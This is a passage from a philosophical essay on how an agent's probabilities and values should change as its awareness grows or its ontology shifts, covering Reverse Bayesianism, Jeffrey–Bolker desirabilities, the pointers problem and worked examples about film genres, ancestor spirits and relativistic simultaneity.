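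Schipper (2025) reports in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that he and a colleague tested this axiom in an experiment and could not reject it. Their experiment only added outcomes to lotteries, so it is weak evidence about discoveries that change a person's whole outlook.

Bolker's algebra contains no lotteries, so an agent that follows the Jeffrey–Bolker theory can't use this axiom. Bradley, who also attaches value to propositions, recommended a similar policy. In a refinement, the agent should keep its old probabilities for the old propositions. In an expansion, it should keep its old beliefs and preferences about how the old possibilities compare with one another.

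### A film in easy French

Steele and Stefánsson argue that a reasonable person can violate Reverse Bayesianism. The viewer's French and German are poor, so when it occurs to her that the film's language might be difficult, she realises that this would affect her enjoyment. She also thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose a film in easy language, which she associates with thrillers. She therefore becomes more confident that the film is a thriller.

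Steele and Stefánsson give no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose she first thought the film was equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. She now thinks the probability that it is in easy language is 0.8, and that 70 per cent of films in easy language are thrillers, compared with 20 per cent of films in difficult language.

| | Easy language | Difficult language | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
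| Thriller | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| Comedy | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

If a thriller has a desirability of 4 and a comedy 10, the film was worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 before she thought about language. It is now worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4. If an evening at home is worth 6.7, she should stay at home, although she likes each genre as much as before.

The policy of keeping the desirability of every old proposition therefore fails. "Thriller", "comedy" and "thriller or comedy" can't all keep their values of 4, 10 and 7 if thrillers are now more likely. She could keep 7 for the film and 4 for a thriller by raising the value of a comedy to 11.5, but she has learned nothing that makes comedies better. It makes more sense to keep the values of the genres and recalculate the value of the film.

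The values of the genres may also have to change, because difficult language would spoil her evening. Suppose she had arrived at 4 for a thriller and 10 for a comedy by imagining films she could follow, and that difficult language makes any film worth 5 less. A thriller is now worth 3.67, a comedy 8 and the film 5.4. If 4 and 10 already allowed for films she wouldn't follow, the film is worth 6.4. Her old preferences don't settle which figure is right, because she had never distinguished between these two cases.

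An agent with utilities for the states "thriller" and "comedy" would face the same question, so the example gives no reason to prefer propositions to states.

### The surprise party

In Steele and Stefánsson's example of an expansion, your partner tells you she will be working late, but you see her go into your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You now doubt the affair more than you doubt that they are just friends.

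Suppose you first gave the affair a probability of 0.9 and the friendship 0.1. You then give the party a probability of 0.5. If there is a party, you think the chance of an affair is only 0.1, and if there isn't, you keep your old odds.

| | One of the old explanations | Planning a party | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affair | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Friendship | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The odds of an affair rather than a friendship were nine to one and are now even. If an affair has a desirability of −100 and a friendship 0, the desirability of your partner's being in that house has risen from −90 to −50. You are right to feel relieved, and your values are still faithful because you care about the same thing as before. An agent that kept the value at −90 would be ignoring what it had learned.

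In this table, the old odds of nine to one still hold in the first column. Steele and Stefánsson call the rule that requires this Awareness Rigidity. It says that the agent's new probabilities, given that one of the old possibilities is true, must equal its old probabilities. The rule allows you to doubt the affair more, because the party has its own column. But in a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so the rule requires the viewer to keep all her old probabilities. The film is a counterexample to the rule in this case. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational agent could violate Awareness Rigidity in an expansion.

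Steele and Stefánsson consider several objections to their examples. A defender of Reverse Bayesianism might claim that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once you have thought of the party. The rule would then never be violated, but it would also have little content, because almost any discovery could change which propositions the agent is considering. Another objection is that the viewer should have expected a thriller all along, since she already knew about the owner. They reply that she couldn't draw that inference before she realised that language was one way a film could be difficult.

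The most plausible defence of Reverse Bayesianism divides the change into two steps. The viewer first becomes aware that the language may be difficult and keeps her old probability ratios, and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step hard to justify, because she receives no new information between the two. But the film ends up worth 6.4 to her whether the change takes one step or two, so Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine its value.

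### Another tenant and another tails

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, uses two examples to argue against a narrower version of the rule. In one, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing from the shower and think that the landlord and Bob are equally likely to be the singer. It then occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the other, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

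Before the discovery, "the singer is a tenant" and "the singer is Bob" both have probability 0.5. If the discovery must leave their ratio unchanged, the other tenant must have probability zero. The same argument gives Stonehenge probability zero. You would be aware of these possibilities but certain that they were false.

The two cases have the same structure, but reasonable people respond to them differently. Learning that there may be another tenant should not change the odds between Bob and the landlord, so you might give each of the three people a probability of one third, which raises the probability that the singer is a tenant to two thirds. Learning that there may be another design should not change the odds between heads and tails, so you might give heads one half, and the lion and Stonehenge one quarter each.

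The desirabilities also diverge. Suppose one bet wins you a prize worth 10 if the singer is a tenant, another wins you a prize worth 10 if the coin lands tails, and each wins nothing otherwise. Both bets were worth 5, but the first is now worth 6.67 while the second is still worth 5. The old probabilities and desirabilities were the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those numbers can give the right answer in both. In an earlier paper, Steele and Stefánsson restricted the rule to cases where the new possibility is not evidence for one old proposition over the other. Mahtani shows that this restriction allows a reasonable answer about the tenant but requires heads and the lion to stay equally likely.

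Mahtani's explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered, like the person who would have shrugged at isotopes before learning about them. You will hardly be surprised to hear of another tenant on your first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, but you will be astonished if you are an old friend of both men and know their small flat well. Your probabilities for Bob and the landlord may be the same in both situations, so the difference must come from something else in your mind. Mahtani compares having such an attitude to knowing the answer to a quiz question that you can't recall. She admits that she can only gesture towards an account of how these attitudes determine the new probabilities, and she excludes radically new concepts.

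Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, offers a different reply to Mahtani. The agent first works out which new propositions correspond to its old ones, then extends its probabilities to the new propositions. If we apply this to Mahtani's examples, your old proposition about Bob the tenant could become "the singer is Bob", and your old proposition about the lion side could become "the coin lands tails". Reverse Bayesianism then gives sensible answers in both cases.

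The first stage is a form of ontology identification. Roussos's model doesn't specify how agents match the propositions, but he proposes that they preserve any earlier reasoning the discovery doesn't affect. That is plausible advice for the coin, because your reason for thinking heads and tails equally likely didn't depend on the lion. It's less useful for the second cell in de Blanc's corridor, because the agent had no recorded reason for wanting to be there.

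### When the old certainty is no longer certain

An expansion also creates a difficulty for desirabilities. Desirability has no natural zero, and a common convention is to give zero to whatever is certain, so that good news has a positive value and bad news a negative one. "Thriller or comedy" was certain until the viewer thought of dramas, so after the expansion the convention gives zero to a different proposition.

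On the original scale, a thriller was worth 4, a comedy 10 and the film 7. Shifting the scale so that certainty has value zero makes them worth −3, 3 and 0. Suppose that a drama has probability 0.2 and would be worth 2 on the original scale, and that the viewer follows Reverse Bayesianism.

| Proposition | Before | After, on the old scale | After, with the new certainty at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
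| Thriller | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| Comedy | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Drama | not considered | −5 | −4 |
| Thriller or comedy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Thriller, comedy or drama | not considered | −1 | 0 |

Either of the last two columns is correct, because they differ only by a shift of 1. But the viewer can't keep her old numbers and also set the new certainty at zero. Let p be the new probability that one of the old possibilities is true. The averaging formula would then require

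p × 0 + (1 − p) × U(new) = 0,

so the new possibility would have a desirability of exactly zero. A drama would have to be as good as the film she had expected, whatever she thinks of dramas. Karni and Vierø mention syphilis as a consequence that Europeans discovered only after reaching the Americas. By this reasoning, they would have had to consider it neither better nor worse than their previous prospects. The value would be determined, but only by a convention about where to put zero.

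Choosing the scale carefully avoids this mistake but doesn't settle whether the viewer's original value of 7 for tonight's film applied to "a thriller or a comedy" or to "whatever is showing". She used to treat these as the same proposition, but now they differ. If the first is worth 7, the second is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6. If the second is worth 7, a drama must also be worth 7.

The answer seems obvious here because her 7 was only the average of 4 and 10. An agent that starts with a utility for each state gets this answer automatically by keeping the utilities of its old states, as Karni and Vierø's axiom requires. An agent whose basic values attach to propositions has three old desirabilities (4, 10 and 7) and must decide which to keep. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory treats all propositions alike, which is usually an advantage, but here it removes useful guidance about that decision.

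### Leaving room for the unforeseen

One way to avoid the problem is to include a catch-all proposition from the start, such as "the film belongs to some other genre". The viewer is then certain that the film is a thriller, a comedy or something else, and remains certain of this after thinking of dramas.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this makes sense. To define "something else", the agent would need to grasp the full range of possibilities and subtract the ones it can describe, but by assumption it can't describe the rest. They prefer an algebra built only from propositions the agent is aware of. In *On Algebra Relativisation*, de Canson replies that their approach absurdly implies that a viewer who can name only thrillers and comedies must be certain that the film is one or the other, and so should be willing to bet her life on it. But she can suspect that other genres exist without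 being able to name any. Similarly, scientists often think that nobody has yet formulated the correct theory of something, and they can be more or less confident of this.

*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) defends the view that all awareness growth is refinement. On this account, the viewer who thinks of dramas divides "something else" into "drama" and the rest, so expansion needs no new theory. This is the strongest reply for someone who attaches value to propositions, because the old algebra already contains everything in coarse form. But the reply requires the catch-all to have a desirability.

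Suppose the viewer gives "some other genre" a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of 5. Whatever is showing is then worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6. When she thinks of dramas, she gives them 0.15 of the 0.2 and leaves 0.05 for genres she still can't name. If the catch-all keeps its desirability of 5, the value x of a drama and the value y of the remaining genres must satisfy

0.15x + 0.05y = 1.

If she values a drama at 2, y must be 14, so a dull discovery would force her to believe that the genres she hasn't thought of are wonderful. She should instead give up the 5, which was only a guess. What was certain still is, but she can't infer the value of what the catch-all turns out to contain from the value she gave the catch-all.

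Karni and Vierø ran into the same issue because the agent in their first model is certain that the true state is among those it knows, even if earlier discoveries have proved it wrong. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) therefore adds a consequence called "none of the above". In its example of two medicines, this produces nine states, and the agent can fully describe only four of them. The extra consequence has its own utility, which is high for someone excited by the unknown and low for someone afraid of it. Like the number v* in the model of Halpern and colleagues, this utility affects choices made before the discovery, but the patient can't use it to work out how bad a particular side effect is.

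Also, some agents have no catch-all. De Canson considers a viewer who believes that no other genre could exist. If the algebra should depend on what an agent takes to be possible, as de Canson suggests, this viewer has no catch-all to divide when someone shows her a drama, so the difficulty about expansion returns.

This agent differs from one that has merely failed to think of dramas. Schipper points out that an agent that gives an event zero probability is certain it won't happen and would bet everything on that, while an agent that is unaware of the event has no view about its negation either. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory doesn't reflect this difference, because the possibility is missing from both agents' algebras.

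### Giving up the old probabilities

If no rule preserves the right beliefs in every case, perhaps an agent may sometimes abandon its old beliefs. Schipper models this with second-order beliefs, which are degrees of confidence in different probability assignments. The agent acts on the assignment it trusts most. When it becomes aware of something new, it extends every assignment by Reverse Bayesianism and then acts on the one it now trusts most, which may be a different one.

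We can apply his example to the film. The viewer has 90 per cent confidence that thrillers and comedies are equally likely and 10 per cent confidence that thrillers have a probability of two thirds. She acts on the assignment she trusts most, which is the first, and values the film at 7. She then notices the difficulty of the language. The first assignment can be extended in many ways, and suppose she divides her confidence in it equally among ten of them, giving each 9 per cent. If she considers only one extension of the second assignment, it keeps the full 10 per cent, so she now acts on it and values the film at 6.

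Every step obeys Reverse Bayesianism, but the viewer appears to an observer to violate it. Schipper suggests that the procedure suits experiences that shake a person's confidence in how she formed her beliefs. But the viewer's opinion changes here only because she divided one assignment into more versions than the other. If she used the average of all the assignments, weighted by her confidence, a thriller would have a probability of about 0.52 and the film a value of 6.9, both before and after. The viewer in Steele and Stefánsson's story has a better reason to change her mind, which comes from her beliefs about the owner and about thrillers.

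In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew takes six arguments for conditionalisation and asks what they imply when awareness grows. Some place no constraint on the new beliefs. Others require the old probabilities to be a weighted average of those the agent might adopt. This is easy to satisfy, because an odd response to one discovery can be balanced by an equally odd response to another. The remaining two require the agent to keep its old probabilities exactly in the case of refinement.

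Pettigrew thinks this last requirement is too strict. Suppose you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics and give "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" a probability of one third each. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew thinks you may reasonably give each of the four positions one quarter, as you would have done if you had known about them all along. This raises your probability that Jan is a liberal from one third to one half.

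In an expansion, the two strict arguments fail for a different reason. They require the agent to choose the new beliefs that it expects, by its old beliefs, to do best. Calculating that expectation requires probabilities for an exhaustive set of possibilities, and the agent has just learned that its set was not exhaustive. It can still have a reason to change its old probabilities. Suppose you give one third each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You will then pay £1 for a bet on each position that returns £3 if she holds it. You break even on the three bets if she holds any of those positions, but you lose £3 if she is a leftist. Once you have thought of leftists, you can see that you might lose and can't gain, so you have a reason to lower at least one of the old probabilities.

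On Pettigrew's view, your old beliefs have authority over your new ones only while you still see the world through them. Awareness growth may cause what he calls a doxastic crisis, in which you step back from some of your beliefs and choose new ones. This usually happens when you realise that you would have started with different probabilities had you known of the new possibility. Most of your beliefs survive, since learning about leftists gives you no reason to reconsider how many white rhinos there are. Pettigrew thinks psychology, not rationality, determines which beliefs lose their authority.

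If this is right, desirabilities can't be more stable than the probabilities used to average them. The viewer may be entitled to value the film at 7 or 6.4, depending on whether noticing the language made her reconsider the odds. Pettigrew mentions a stricter view, on which the evidence alone determines what anyone should believe, so there would always be a correct probability that the film is a drama, whatever the viewer thought before. But that probability wouldn't settle how good a drama would be for her. Most of this literature doesn't address that question, and Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, take an agent's basic values as given and leave the analysis of those values to others.

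## Caring about spirits that do not exist

An agent that learns about isotopes, or thinks of a film genre it had overlooked, still has everything it cared about before. But in elimination, a proposition the agent valued turns out to be impossible, or to have no clear meaning, and drops out of its model. LessWrong's short encyclopedia entry *ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as the clear human example. The believer's goals become "obsolete and maybe even nonsense", and the person has to rebuild them. Attaching value to propositions might seem to offer little help here, since the valued proposition is the one that disappears.

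### The pointers problem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth based *The Pointers Problem* on the observation that people value things they infer, not things they sense. Light reaches a person's eyes, and the person concludes that there are trees, cars and other people nearby. These inferred things are latent variables, which a model uses to explain observations but which nobody observes directly. Wentworth represented a person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world, and argued that most of the inputs to that person's utility function are latent variables. The person may never learn the true values of these variables. For example, someone who pays to have a name engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system cares whether the engraver did it, but may never find out.

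Wentworth wants other people to be happy, and merely believing that they are would not satisfy him. If he valued the happiness of ghosts in the same way, he would want ghosts to actually be happy, even though there may be no ghosts. He concluded that human values may make no sense outside people's models of the world, so that talk of their "actually being satisfied" is a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of object.

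Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, each latent variable in people's model of the world corresponds to in reality. Trees are an easy case because they form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with very different concepts could still notice that examining one tree reveals something about others. Ghosts and perpetual motion machines probably correspond to nothing. A machine built to help people inherits their mistakes if it adopts their model, but if it uses a better one, the things they care about may not appear in it.

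Vanessa Kosoy reviewed this post too. She considered its problem very similar to de Blanc's, except that de Blanc described one agent changing its model and Wentworth described a translation from a person's model to a machine's.

### Losing a belief the agent had allowed for

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Demski tried to clarify the ghost example because it had confused people. He pointed out that if there are no ghosts, nobody has to worry about whether they are happy.

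A small example supports his view. A woman assigns probability 0.6 to her ancestors' spirits being content, 0.3 to their being unhappy, and 0.1 to there being no spirits. These possibilities have desirabilities of 10, −10 and 0, so her situation is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 3. Making an offering would raise the probability that the spirits are content to 0.8 and lower the probability that they are unhappy to 0.1, but the effort would reduce the desirability of each outcome by 1. With the offering, her situation is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 6.

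Now she begins to doubt. If she keeps the relative odds of content and unhappy spirits the same, her values change as follows.

| Probability that there are no spirits | Value without an offering | Value with an offering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | −0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

She stops making offerings once her doubt passes about 0.78. This is not an ontological crisis, because every option has a value throughout, her original preferences fix that value, and she would still want her ancestors content if she thought she had any in the spirit world. It makes no difference whether she values propositions or has a utility function on three states. If she had dreaded a world without spirits and valued it at −20 instead of 0, she would have been sadder in every row, but she would have stopped making offerings at the same point, because an offering can't bring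 spirits into existence.

### When everything else rested on the belief

Demski then made the example harder. Almost everyone the woman knows tries to please the ancestors, and she believes that honesty and diligence matter, and that one shouldn't murder relatives, because of what the ancestors want. If she learns that the spirits do not exist, much more than her offerings is at stake. Demski still saw no serious problem if her beliefs already include how she would respond, since a machine that understood her well enough could work out what she would want. The crisis comes if she would not know what to do with herself and does not now trust whatever she would come to believe.

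He listed three ways she might respond. She could drop the explanation but keep the values, and go on thinking that lying is bad. She could drop every value she had explained by the ancestors and keep the rest, such as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing outside ceremonies. Or she could try to work out what she would have valued without the belief and where it had warped her judgment. In a comment, he added that she could keep trying to please the ancestors in some more abstract sense.

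Suppose it had never occurred to her that there might be no spirits. She thinks they are content with probability two thirds and unhappy with probability one third, so her situation is worth 3.33. Then she thinks of a world without spirits and gives it probability q. The averaging formula now makes her situation worth (1 − q) × 3.33 + q × n, where n is the value of that world. The formula works with any n, including −20 and 10.

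Her old preferences lack more than this one number. Because she was certain that there were spirits, "I tell the truth" and "I tell the truth and there are spirits" were the same proposition in her algebra. Strictly, every preference she had was about a world with spirits, even her preferences about the weather. She can carry most of them over easily by matching the old "it rains" with the new "it rains", as Roussos recommended for other discoveries. Her preference for honesty is harder to carry over, because the spirits were her reason for it.

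Her old preferences may still contain a clue. Two believers, for example, can each tell a profitable lie. Both give "I tell the truth" a desirability of 8 and "I lie" a desirability of 2, and both think the spirits will be content with probability 0.9 if they tell the truth. They differ in what they expect after a lie and in how they rank the more specific possibilities.

| | Chance that the spirits are content | Desirability if content | Desirability if unhappy | Average |
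|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either believer tells the truth | 0.9 | 10 | −10 | 8 |
| First believer lies | 0.5 | 12 | −8 | 2 |
| Second believer lies | 0.75 | 7 | −13 | 2 |

The first believer rates lying 2 units better than honesty when the spirits feel the same either way, so she is honest only to please them. The second rates lying 3 units worse even then, so she objects to lying itself. If those differences carry over to a world without spirits, the first should now lie and the second should keep telling the truth. This is Demski's selective response, and it fits both believers. Keeping all the old values would make the first believer honest for no reason, and dropping every value explained by the spirits would make the second lie against her own values.

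This is an advantage of having preferences over finely divided propositions, though a utility function on equally detailed states would contain the same clue. Using the clue requires assuming that a difference in value that holds whether the spirits are content or unhappy also holds if there are no spirits. This assumption doesn't follow from the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms. It is plausible for lying, but less so for courage that someone values only as a way to live up to the ancestors they believe are watching.

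The method also fails for the most devout believers. A believer who is certain that the spirits resent every lie gives "I lie and the spirits are content" a probability of zero, so that proposition isn't in her algebra, and neither is "I tell the truth and the spirits resent my lying". She may then have no ranking that separates honesty from the spirits' approval. The more closely she ties her values to the spirits, the less we can infer from her preferences about what she would want without them.

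How common such people are is open to dispute. A commenter on Demski's post thought that most of a person's motives don't depend on ghosts, so someone who stopped believing in them would still protect their family. One can contrive minds for which this is false, but these did not worry the commenter. Another noted that if there are no ghosts, something else must explain why a person lights incense for them, and that they may do it to conform or because they like the smell. Both commenters are probably right about most people, but neither gives a way to tell how much of a value would remain if it did depend on believing in ghosts.

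Kosoy's review of Wentworth's post describes a way to keep a utility function through such a change. The agent begins with a coarse model of the world, which gives each state a reward and deliberately leaves many probabilities open. Every detailed hypothesis the agent can consider comes with a map from the hypothesis's states to the coarse ones, and the map must respect the coarse model's rules about how the world changes. Each detailed state gets the reward of the coarse state it maps to. This agent only considers hypotheses that already come with a translation, whereas de Blanc's agent had to search for one after the change.

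The coarse model can never change. If its only states are "spirits content" and "spirits unhappy", then every hypothesis, however scientific, has to assign each moment to one or the other. One hypothesis might count the spirits as content whenever the harvest is good, and another might count them as always content. If both predict the same observations, no evidence can favour either. Kosoy acknowledged that her proposal leaves open what an agent can hope to learn when observation can't distinguish its hypotheses. Spirits that leave no trace are an example of this. She would presumably want the coarse model to include a state without spirits, but the model's designer would have to think of that state in advance.

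### "If ghosts exist, I want them to be happy"

A commenter who discussed ghosts with Demski saw no crisis in the example. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy if there are any can go on wanting this without believing in them, because the desire is conditional.

This is correct for someone who only doubts that the spirits exist, and the Jeffrey–Bolker theory represents it directly. The woman who gave "no spirits" a probability of 0.99 still ranked "the spirits are content" above "the spirits are unhappy" by the same 20 points as before. Her desire had not changed, though it now had almost no effect on her choices.

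The reply is much weaker when applied to the duties that rested on the belief. She can also keep the value "If my ancestors exist, I want to please them by being honest" after losing the belief, but it gives her no reason to be honest once she is sure that they don't exist. If all her values took this form, they would be defined, determined and faithful, but they couldn't guide her choices, because every option would have the same value. Demski granted the commenter's point about ghosts and replied with the case of ancestor worship.

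She could get guidance back by asking what her ancestors would want if they existed, much as someone might take a character in a novel as a model. This is close to Demski's more abstract notion of pleasing the ancestors. But "my family's stories describe ancestors who would approve of this" is a different proposition from "my ancestors approve of this", because it is about the stories and can be true in a world without spirits. Her old preferences don't oblige her to care about it, though she may have good reasons to start, since the stories may contain a lot of good sense.

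### Deleting what the agent rules out

If the woman becomes completely certain that there are no spirits, the Jeffrey–Bolker theory can no longer represent her conditional desire. Its axioms exclude propositions of probability zero, so "the spirits are content" and "the spirits are unhappy" both become the necessarily false proposition, and she no longer prefers content spirits to unhappy ones.

Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein defended this feature in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025). They proposed two conditions for a theory that treats an agent as part of the physical world. *Richness* requires the model to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about its own choices. *Austerity* requires the model to include only what the agent thinks is possible.

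Herrmann and colleagues argued that Savage's theory fails both conditions. An agent in his theory has no probabilities for its own acts, because acts aren't events. It also has to rank every function from states to consequences, including an act that brings about nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. They quoted Bolker's complaint that it is unreasonable to demand preferences about things a person feels cannot occur. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, an agent can leave such things out.

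Austerity is convincing as a limit on what a theory may demand of an agent, because nobody should have to rank absurd gambles to count as rational. It is a separate question whether an agent should lose a sensible preference when it becomes certain that the preferred thing is impossible.

One commenter on the post thought that austerity has a strange relationship with counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. One of the post's authors replied that this was a feature. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one of which contains $100, and says after choosing the wrong one, "I should have entered the other room." Austerity would rule out thinking about a choice that certainly didn't happen, but we can understand the remark as a lesson for the next choice. The author conceded that some counterfactuals can't be reconstructed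 this way. The believer's regret seems to be one of them. When she wishes her ancestors were still somewhere, she isn't learning anything for next time, because there is no next time. Before she lost her faith, she preferred having contented ancestors to having none, and afterwards she can't even express that preference.

Another commenter objected that a probability of zero doesn't make something impossible. A constant of nature may be equally likely to take any value in some range, so each exact value has a probability of zero even though one of them must be correct. Bolker's algebra avoids this problem because it contains ranges of values but no exact ones. But an agent might still care about something that the algebra could never have contained. For example, a physicist might hope that a constant is exactly a whole number. In a continuous range, that outcome has a probability of zero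 from the outset, so the physicist could only hope that the constant is very close to a whole number.

Evidence alone seldom makes anyone certain. If what the woman observes could also have occurred in a world with spirits, conditionalisation never lowers the probability of spirits to zero. Her desire is therefore never deleted, which can leave her worse off. Suppose unhappy spirits are 10 million points worse than content ones, and an offering makes them 20 percentage points more likely to be content if they exist. If the probability that there are spirits is one in a million, an offering is worth 0.000001 × 0.2 × 10,000,000 = 2 points, so she keeps making offerings even if she gives up 1 point each time. Similarly, the diamond maximizer ignored the real world to make diamonds outside a gigantic computer it almost certainly wasn't in. She would stop if she deleted the spirits, but under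 the theory she may not do so until she is certain they don't exist.

Deletion also makes it harder to go back. If she regains her faith ten years later, her old preferences about spirits are no longer in the algebra, and the theory doesn't require her new ones to resemble them. An agent could keep a record of its former values, much as people remember what they used to care about, but the information it needs would then be in that record and not in its current preference ordering. Herrmann and colleagues did not claim that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory solves every problem of an agent that is part of its world. Their case for it concerns how well an algebra fits the agent's beliefs at one time.

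### Propositions without a definite meaning

The woman's belief was false, but other propositions drop out of a model because they turn out to have no definite meaning. Two friends, one on Earth and one on Mars, want to raise a glass at exactly the same moment. In relativity, whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on the observer's motion. If the planets are ten light-minutes apart and the toasts are simultaneous for one observer, another who moves relative to the first at 30 kilometres a second along the line between the planets, roughly the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, will find that the toasts were about 0.06 seconds apart, and neither observer is mistaken.

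We can't treat "the toasts are simultaneous" as simply false, because then its negation would be true, and "the toasts are not simultaneous" has the same defect. An algebra must contain the negation of each of its propositions. An agent that learns there are no spirits can condition on "there are no spirits", provided it had considered that possibility. But no proposition in the friends' old algebra expresses what they have learned about time, so they have to drop both the proposition and its negation, along with every combination that contains either.

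Unlike spirits, absolute simultaneity has possible replacements. The friends can aim for toasts that are simultaneous as judged from the Earth, Mars or the Sun, and they probably won't care which, since the difference is a fraction of a second. If they did care, they would have to choose between several replacements, as the diamond maximizer did with isotopes. De Blanc's atoms could be like either case, depending on whether anything in the quantum model can replace them.

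An intermediate case is Demski's example of depression. People talk about depression as one condition, but many psychologists believe that it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Demski imagined people who want to eliminate depression but can't understand this theory, and a machine that understands the details but has no concept of depression. Demski suggested that the machine should use models that, by the people's own standards, track what they care about. It should not go back to their cruder model or aim to convince them that depression has gone. People might reasonably trust an expert with a much better theory of depression to judge how depressed someone is, even when their own impression differs.

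This works because the expert's theory still concerns the same suffering. It also helps the two friends, since a physicist can tell them how closely timed their toasts are by any clock they choose. But a well-informed expert on spirits would report that there are no spirits to track. Demski therefore said that the ancestor worshipper needs philosophical help to decide how to change her mind, and that this is the essence of the problem.

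A person can also have confident beliefs about a proposition before noticing that it has no definite meaning. A commenter on the post by Herrmann and colleagues described someone who wakes on seven days, each time with no memory of the earlier ones, and guesses which of two envelopes contains money. The money's location depends on the person's previous choice. Someone who always picks envelope 1 finds money there only on the first day, so assigning a probability of one half to its being there leads to bad bets. But someone who acts on a probability of one seventh picks envelope 2, and then the money is usually in envelope 1. The commenter concluded that "today the money is in envelope 1" is not a proposition with a probability, because "today" doesn't refer to a single day in the experiment.

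The reply was that "today" needs a precise meaning, which existing theories of beliefs about one's own position in time could supply, and that richness covers whatever is part of the agent's theory of the world. This reasonably describes an agent's beliefs, but it also lets an agent satisfy richness and austerity while valuing something with no definite content. Austerity removes only what the agent thinks impossible, and the friends thought simultaneous toasts were easily possible.

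### Which values survive

In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), Richard Ngo, who writes on AI alignment, distinguished several ways in which people's picture of the world has improved. People used to explain fire and disease by spirits and curses, then by phlogiston and miasmas, and now by oxidation and bacteria, discarding the earlier concepts at each step. They kept other concepts, such as absolute space and time, as approximations. Ngo asked whether people's values would grow more or less alike as their picture improved, if they restated those values in a reasonable way each time.

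He thought that a change in how people understand the world could make their values more alike or less alike. An egoist who comes to think that being the same person over time is a matter of degree may start to care about people who are partly him, which brings him closer to a utilitarian who cares about everyone's pleasure. Two people who refuse to coerce others may come to think of the mind as made of competing parts, and one of them may then also refuse to bully parts of himself through guilt, while the other sees nothing wrong with it. The ancestor worshippers could also diverge, since two people with the same beliefs and duties might choose different responses from Demski's list.

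Ngo did rule out valuing people's souls while saying that souls are not a meaningful concept. He wrote that most people would call this irrational. The propositional theory partly supports him, because if "her soul is at peace" expresses nothing, such a person has no proposition to prefer. But someone who continues to pay for prayers still has a legitimate preference for prayers. Ngo's reply to people who don't mind being irrational is that others can exploit them through a series of bets. This works only if their preferences conflict, like the mismatched prices for "A", "B" and "A or B" in the account of logical induction. Someone who steadily pays the same price for each prayer has no such conflict, so a bookmaker can't make a sure profit from him.

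A common reply to such worries is that people still valued one another after they gave up the idea of an immortal soul. One LessWrong commenter compared a believer who loses God to a child who comes home expecting a cake and finds that his mother was too busy to bake it. The child is disappointed, but his values are the same. The comparison suits someone who merely wished that God existed but, as others objected, not someone who thinks that God makes other things good, because the child never thought that the cake made his toys worth having.

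The reply fits souls better, but it proves less than it seems to. To someone who is certain that all people and nothing else have souls, "she is a person" and "she has a soul" are the same proposition, like the two descriptions of the second cell in de Blanc's corridor. Once that certainty is gone, the old preferences are compatible with valuing either persons or souls. Most people went on valuing persons, which is good evidence about human beings and supports the commenter who thought that few motives depend on ghosts. But much of the change happened between generations. Many people who had believed in souls all their lives died without revising their values, and their descendants grew up with a different concept of a person. The commenter also suggested that perhaps only what survives a change of ontology should count as a value. That would make the reply true by definition, and it wouldn't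 help the woman find out in advance which of her concerns were values.

Wei Dai's LessWrong post on ontological crises in humans described people as keeping their old picture of the world and adding rules of thumb from physics. Dai thought this rather clever. It spares people from having to decide which patterns of moving particles are pain. Ngo gives a very similar practice, pretending to have the old ontology and acting on the old values, as an example of an unreasonable way to restate one's values. The practice Dai described is reasonable for pain and tables, because a person who thinks in those terms can still predict almost everything that matters to them. A woman who keeps making offerings to spirits she no longer believes in loses 1 each time and gains nothing in return, unless she has come to value the custom itself.

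## What "temperature" refers to after a change of physics

The two friends in the last example had to drop "the toasts are simultaneous" because relativity gives it no definite meaning. Other sentences survive a change of theory, but their meaning may change unnoticed. An agent that matches the old "it rains" with the new "it rains" assumes that both express the same proposition. This is uncontroversial for rain, but if the assumption sometimes needs a defence, attaching value to propositions doesn't remove the need for ontology identification. The agent no longer has to translate a utility function, but it still has to find out what its propositions mean in the new model.

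Temperature, de Blanc's original example, is a harder case than rain because physicists revised their account of what it is. Suppose an agent gives "this sample is warm" a desirability of 10 and "this sample is not warm" a desirability of 0, where "warm" means at least 40 °C, or about 313 kelvins (K).

### A crystal with two temperatures

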